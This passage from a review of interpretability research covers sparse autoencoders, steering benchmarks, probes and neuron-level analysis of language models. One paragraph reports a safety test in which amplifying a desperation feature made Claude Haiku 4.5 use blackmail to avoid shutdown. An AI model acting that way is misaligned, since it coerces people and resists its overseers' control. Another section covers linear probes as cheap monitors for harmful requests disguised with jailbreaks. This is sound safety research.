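- Independence is the change that a concept's own feature causes in it, divided by the sum of the changes that other concepts' features cause in it.

Both ratios ignore the signs of the changes. Neither counts changes to other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more positive makes it less negative. For example, if the feature for positive sentiment changes the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2, of past tense by 1 and of science by 3, its selectivity is 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5.

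The table gives the average scores when the correlation in the training data was only 0.1.

| SAE | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that a feature's effects on other concepts add up to four times its effect on its own. That is poor, but still better than the 0.11 to 0.14 that a feature would score if it moved every value equally. This baseline is low because the sum covers seven to nine other concept values. Some concepts did much better than average, with a best independence score of 1.67 for sparse shift autoencoders on Gemma.

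Correlated training data did not cause the side effects. The pattern was similar when the correlation was 0.9, and the selectivity of TopK features on Gemma even rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

Interactions between features did not cause them either. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the sum of the features' separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

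Features can be unselective even when they do not interact, as in the mixed code of a disc's position and size, (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂). Adding 1 to the first coordinate raises both position and size by ½. Adding 1 to the second raises position by ½ and lowers size by ½, so each coordinate changes both factors. Doing both raises position by 1 and leaves size unchanged, which is the sum of the separate effects, so the coordinates do not interact. Effects add whenever the path from the edited layer to the measurement is roughly linear, but selectivity also depends on the direction of the edit.

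The experiment covers only four concepts, all of them categories, in a narrow range of sentences. The last-layer probes were accurate on ordinary activations, but setting a feature to five times its maximum produces activations unlike any the probes were trained on. Some of the measured side effects may therefore be probe errors rather than changes in what the model would have written.

### Changing one fact at a time

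A benchmark can avoid this problem by using the words a model produces. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can find a part of a model's activations that holds one attribute of a thing and nothing else. Its examples include 3,552 cities, each labeled with its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method yields a subspace that is meant to encode "continent". To test it, researchers run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copy the activations in that subspace, and paste them in while the model processes a sentence about Paris. If the subspace encodes the continent, the model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". If it encodes nothing else, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

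The Cause score is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute changes as intended, and the Isolate score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The Disentangle score is their average. A Disentangle score of 0.5 is easy to get, because pasting nothing gives an Isolate score of 1 and a Cause score of 0, and pasting everything usually gives the reverse.

Huang and colleagues compared principal component analysis, SAEs, probes and several other methods on Llama 2 7B. The best was a new version of distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to train a subspace until pasting it produces the right answer. The new version also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged. Its success is unsurprising, since it optimises for both halves of the score, while an SAE or a probe optimises for neither. However, it requires someone to list the attributes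 to protect.

Some attributes may also be impossible to isolate perfectly. A city's country determines its continent, so a model has no obvious way to change Paris's country to Japan while keeping its continent as Europe.

### SAEs against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a much wider range of concepts. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, it drew 500 concepts from existing descriptions of SAE features. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the methods that need labels.

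The detection test measures how often a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that only repeats the concept gets no credit.

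| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Simply asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering. SAEs were well behind on both tests.

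The table also shows that detection performance is a poor guide to steering performance. Linear probes were among the best detectors but among the worst at steering, as one would expect if their weights are suited to detecting a concept but not to changing it. Using labels to choose a better SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

High detection scores are also weak evidence about the language model, because a classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using any activations, scored 0.914.

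Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' results. An automatic process wrote the labels, and it tends to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. A feature with a wrong label scores lower because it is tested on a concept it doesn't represent.

### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. People usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but some features mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly influence the model's next word.

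To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues first multiply a feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains V tokens, the score is approximately

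(1 − r/V) p.

Features in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. Few features scored high on both. A feature in layer 8 that detected the word "primary" had an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

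They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with high output scores. They described the result as a two- to threefold improvement.

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
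| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the improvement came before any filtering, perhaps because the repeat used different instructions or because the automated judge was unstable. Within the repeat, filtering multiplied the unfiltered score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by only 1.2 in layer 31. The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because filtering drops the concepts whose features score badly, while LoRA and prompting were tested on all of them.

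In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got SAEs close to LoRA's score with a different method. They matched features to tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to have mattered more. Prompting still did better, and they described steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model.

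Both papers show that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept chosen in advance. The evidence is more favourable for narrow tasks. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studied how GPT-2 Small identifies who receives something in a sentence, such as the person John gave a drink to. On this task, newer SAEs were competitive with features built from labels in both disentanglement and control.

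How easy a feature is to interpret only weakly predicts how well it steers a model. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* reports a rank correlation of about 0.3 between the two. It proposes choosing features by how much they change the model's distribution over next tokens, which improved steering by 52.52% compared with choosing them by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the features chosen this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared.

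This debate also applies to the results of Mueller and colleagues. The scores in the table above come from steering with the features that correlated best with each concept in the input, so they may understate how selective the best available features are. Mueller and colleagues knew of this problem and also tested features chosen by gradients, which estimate how much each feature affects the output.

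### Patterns in the data or parts of the model?

More fundamentally, a feature might not do what its description suggests because an SAE learns from the activations of one layer without seeing what later layers do with them. It can therefore find patterns in the activations that the model never uses.

Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE could have one feature each for red, blue, square and circle, with two active for each object. Or it could have one feature for each of the four combinations, with only one active at a time. Sparsity favours the combinations, even though the model computes with colour and shape. The activations could be identical if later layers responded to the combinations instead, so no method that uses only this layer's activations could determine which description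 fits the model.

Calculations can also leave by-products in the activations. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their outputs, which corresponds to a single direction in a ten-dimensional space. The activations also vary with x along the nine perpendicular directions, but later layers don't use that variation. An SAE is trained to reconstruct all of the variation, and nothing in its training objective singles out the direction that the next layer uses.

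This is a strong argument against treating SAE features as the parts of a model's computation, but a weaker one against using them at all. Learning that a model represents red squares is informative even if the model handles colour and shape separately. Steering can also show that a model does not use a direction, but only after someone has found the direction and thought of a suitable test.

One response is to include information about later layers. In 2026, Anthropic tried this with features from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a component's output instead of reconstructing its input. Two features seemed to represent "green", judging by the text that activated them and the words they promoted. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one of the features changed the model's answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

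The features differed in which later features they influenced. The ineffective feature was connected to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. When the question was about the hex value of green, suppressing this feature did change the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which one. It scored 0 if it ranked the right feature first and 1 if it ranked it last, so random guessing would average 0.5. When Claude saw only the texts that activated each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. When it also saw the words that each feature promoted and its connections to later features, the score improved to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and even the better score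 is far from 0.

The same approach helped in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally refused to do so. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model use blackmail when amplified.

### Where reading a concept is enough

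Many uses only require reading a concept, so side effects from steering do not matter. Ordinary probes already work well for concepts that people can label, and researchers have looked for cases where SAEs would improve on them.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 classification datasets. They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, such as few examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. Their main comparison tried several methods on each dataset and kept the one that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might. In ordinary conditions, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the datasets, but average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes did not consistently help in the difficult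 conditions either.

An accurate feature can be narrower than it looks. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On sentences translated into French, its score dropped to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase.

These results cover only one possible use of SAEs, which is building a better classifier from a few readable features. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that even the model's true concepts might give only a small advantage over ordinary probes.

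Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025 for a practical safety task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the test requests were disguised with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on these new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 SAE features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks.

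Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also performed worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAE had probably lost some of the relevant information. The team gave SAE research a lower priority but did not conclude that SAEs were useless.

Smith and colleagues were also surprised by how well the linear probes did, and expected them to be useful as monitors for unsafe behaviour that take little compute. An activation vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so a probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token, whereas the model needs roughly 9 billion. The probe can also reuse activations the model has already computed.

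A monitor of this kind depends heavily on its training examples. The harmful and harmless prompts in the DeepMind project came from different collections and differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. A probe could have learned to detect the bracket instead of the harm. With the help of SAE features, the team quickly noticed such differences and removed them before training the probes.

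## Do trained networks need untangling at all?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they believe individual neurons mix too many concepts to be readable. In 2026, several groups challenged that belief by studying the neurons of language models directly. They argue, in part, that a network's architecture treats its neurons differently from other directions.

### Why neurons might be natural units

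Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream for each token. Every layer reads this vector r and adds two results to it:

r_new = r + a + m.

Here a comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and m comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part that contains the neurons.

The axes of the residual stream have no special role. If we rotated r, along with everything layers write to it, and adjusted the weights that read from it to undo the rotation, the model would make exactly the same predictions. A VAE's round prior is also unchanged by rotation.

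Rotating the neurons does change the computation, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU sets the negative one to zero, giving (1, 0). If we first replace the inputs with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, we get (0, 1.41). ReLU leaves these numbers unchanged, and undoing the rotation gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

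Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form what researchers call a privileged basis. This is an inductive bias, much like the independent noise in a VAE's encoder. Neither guarantees that the favoured axes match concepts people would recognise.

Many recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is

SiLU(g) × u,

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the residual stream. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative, so g acts as a gate. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u = 2 and −5.7 if u = −2. With g = −3 and u = 2, it is only −0.28. The neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Its positive and negative activations, called its two poles, therefore push the stream in opposite directions.

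### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a set of units that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is".

They scored a circuit by how much the model still preferred the correct verb when they fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. For example, if the full model's preference is 4, and fixing every unit reduces it to 0, a circuit that preserves 3.6 has a faithfulness score of 0.9. They also fixed only the units inside the circuit, which should remove most of the preference.

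In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, so they were about as small as circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had looked worse before. First, earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, m, which is the sum of the neurons' vectors and has no privileged axes. Circuits built from m needed about 100 times as many units. Second, earlier researchers used a noisier method to estimate each unit's importance.

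The team then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons important to this question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Adjusting the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 such questions tested, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

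However, the neurons in a small circuit could also take part in many unrelated tasks. One of the higher-scoring neurons in an agreement circuit had an automatically generated description about chemical production. Either the description was poor or the neuron did more than help with agreement. Picking 23 neurons by hand also favours the readable ones.

### A second look at the early evidence

The strongest claim that trained networks don't need untangling came in October 2026, in Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata had helped establish the view that the essay rejects. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in an unusual combination of neurons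 for later layers to decode. This became a founding example of superposition.

Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

InceptionV1's last layer had seemed even more tangled, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In smaller networks, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.

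This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, because a shortage of neurons should make a network mix unrelated concepts. It is weaker evidence about language models. Neurons can also mix concepts without superposition if the concepts have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. The mixed code for a disc's position and size is an example, with two factors and two coordinates. There is contrary evidence from another image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components explained AlexNet's activations more completely and understandably than neurons did.

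Earlier studies of language models, including one by Bricken and colleagues, had also found few interpretable neurons. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata credits the improvement since then to newer models and better tools. For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* but also seemed to respond to unrelated text. In many of those cases, the next word turned out to be "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. But the standard may also have become easier to meet. Bricken's rater also judged weak activations, whereas the newer work gives more weight to strong ones.

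### What counts as one job?

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The audits mainly test whether the things that activate a pole belong together, and Cammarata allows for related offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A stricter judge might count these as two or three jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

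Counting the poles that pass also gives a higher figure than counting the neurons in which both poles pass. If 90% of poles pass and a neuron's two poles are independent, both pass in only 81% of neurons. Even a neuron that passes at both poles can have a different function at each.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others used a definition based on the network's computation. They traced which earlier parts of the model caused a neuron to activate and which later parts used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". In another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

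A neuron's concept can also be defined by what the neuron adds to the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the same contribution for unrelated inputs. It makes the word "John" more likely both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because this is a share of cases rather than of neurons, it cannot be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%.

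The "John" neuron passes a test based on output but would fail one that required related inputs. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, and argues that only two are essential. The unit must correspond to one variable that the model's computation uses, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation. By this standard, coherent inputs and a short description are not enough. The modes of Tigges and colleagues come closest to testing the first requirement.

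Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways.

- A model used the description to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The model estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token. These estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
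- New text based on the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description would rule most of it out. The repair test is more demanding. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) warns that a description can also do well by listing several unrelated triggers, so accurate descriptions do not prove that each neuron responds to only one concept.

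### How much depends on the model and the text?

Focusing on strong activations is reasonable only if the weak ones matter little. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many small MLPs, or experts, in each layer. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

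This figure excludes a shared expert that processes every token and that the team did not alter. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a research group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% within the same limit on loss.

The group also measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within that limit. Among dense models, which have no separate experts, larger ones needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

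| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

For the largest Gemma 3 model, this is about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers. By comparison, the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token, although their reconstructions were incomplete. A larger model may need more neurons because it uses more concepts per token, so the higher count doesn't show that each neuron represents more concepts. But the extra neurons make a complete explanation of any one prediction longer.

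The router may also explain some of the apparent order. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. The group had not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. *The Expert Strikes Back*, by contrast, suggests that the experts' sparsity pushes individual neurons towards single meanings.

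Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts the Goodfire results came from. People want interpretability partly to anticipate a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the critic suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

Average loss could easily hide problems with such texts. Suppose a model's loss averages 2 nats per token, and removing weak activations adds 5 nats on one token in a thousand. The average rises by only 0.005 nats, or 0.25%, even though the model fails badly on those tokens. In safety work, the rare cases may matter most.

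### Concepts spread over many neurons

Whole concepts could still be hard to find even if individual neurons were readable. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) therefore looks for groups of neurons behind recurring behaviours.

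Single neurons make weaker detectors when a concept is spread across many of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine evidence from many neurons, which may explain its advantage. For steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

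Some experiments suggest that ordinary neurons can still be heavily mixed. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose neurons were easy to interpret because only a fixed number could be active at a time. The researchers then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, so a privileged basis does not prevent mixing. But a layer trained to copy another may be organised differently from one trained to predict text.

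Transcoders, which learn features by predicting an MLP's output, provide evidence for both sides. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that some transcoder features are near copies of single neurons, and that only these reappeared after retraining from a different random seed. The other features varied between runs but included many interpretable concepts that the neurons did not provide. Neurons may therefore be the most stable units available but not cover all of a model's concepts.

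The residual stream may need untangling even if the neurons do not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons each write their own vector to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so the rest must overlap. Methods that read concepts from the residual stream, including many probes and SAEs, must still handle that overlap and the stream's lack of privileged axes.

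### Would readable neurons be disentangled?

A neuron can have one clear function and still be entangled in the original sense. For example, a neuron that is active only for large discs on the left responds to both size and position, whereas a disentangled coordinate responds to only one factor. Three more neurons could cover the other combinations of size and position. Adding the activations of the two "large" neurons would then show whether a disc is large, and adding those of the two "left" neurons would show whether it is on the left. This code would be explicit, because weighted sums recover both factors, but neither modular nor compact.

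Many neurons in language models probably resemble this one, because nonlinear layers are useful largely for detecting combinations. By the 2026 studies' definition of clean, a neuron can also respond weakly to other things, and a concept can occupy many neurons. This definition is therefore looser than the property disentanglement researchers wanted from a VAE.

Readable neurons would not contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because the nonlinearity and the task of predicting text both favour some solutions over others, which unlabelled data alone cannot do. But nobody has proved that these biases lead to neurons that match human concepts, so the evidence for readable neurons comes entirely from examining trained models.

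SAE features may describe patterns in the activations that the model never uses. Neurons avoid this problem because the model computes with them, whether or not anyone can interpret them.
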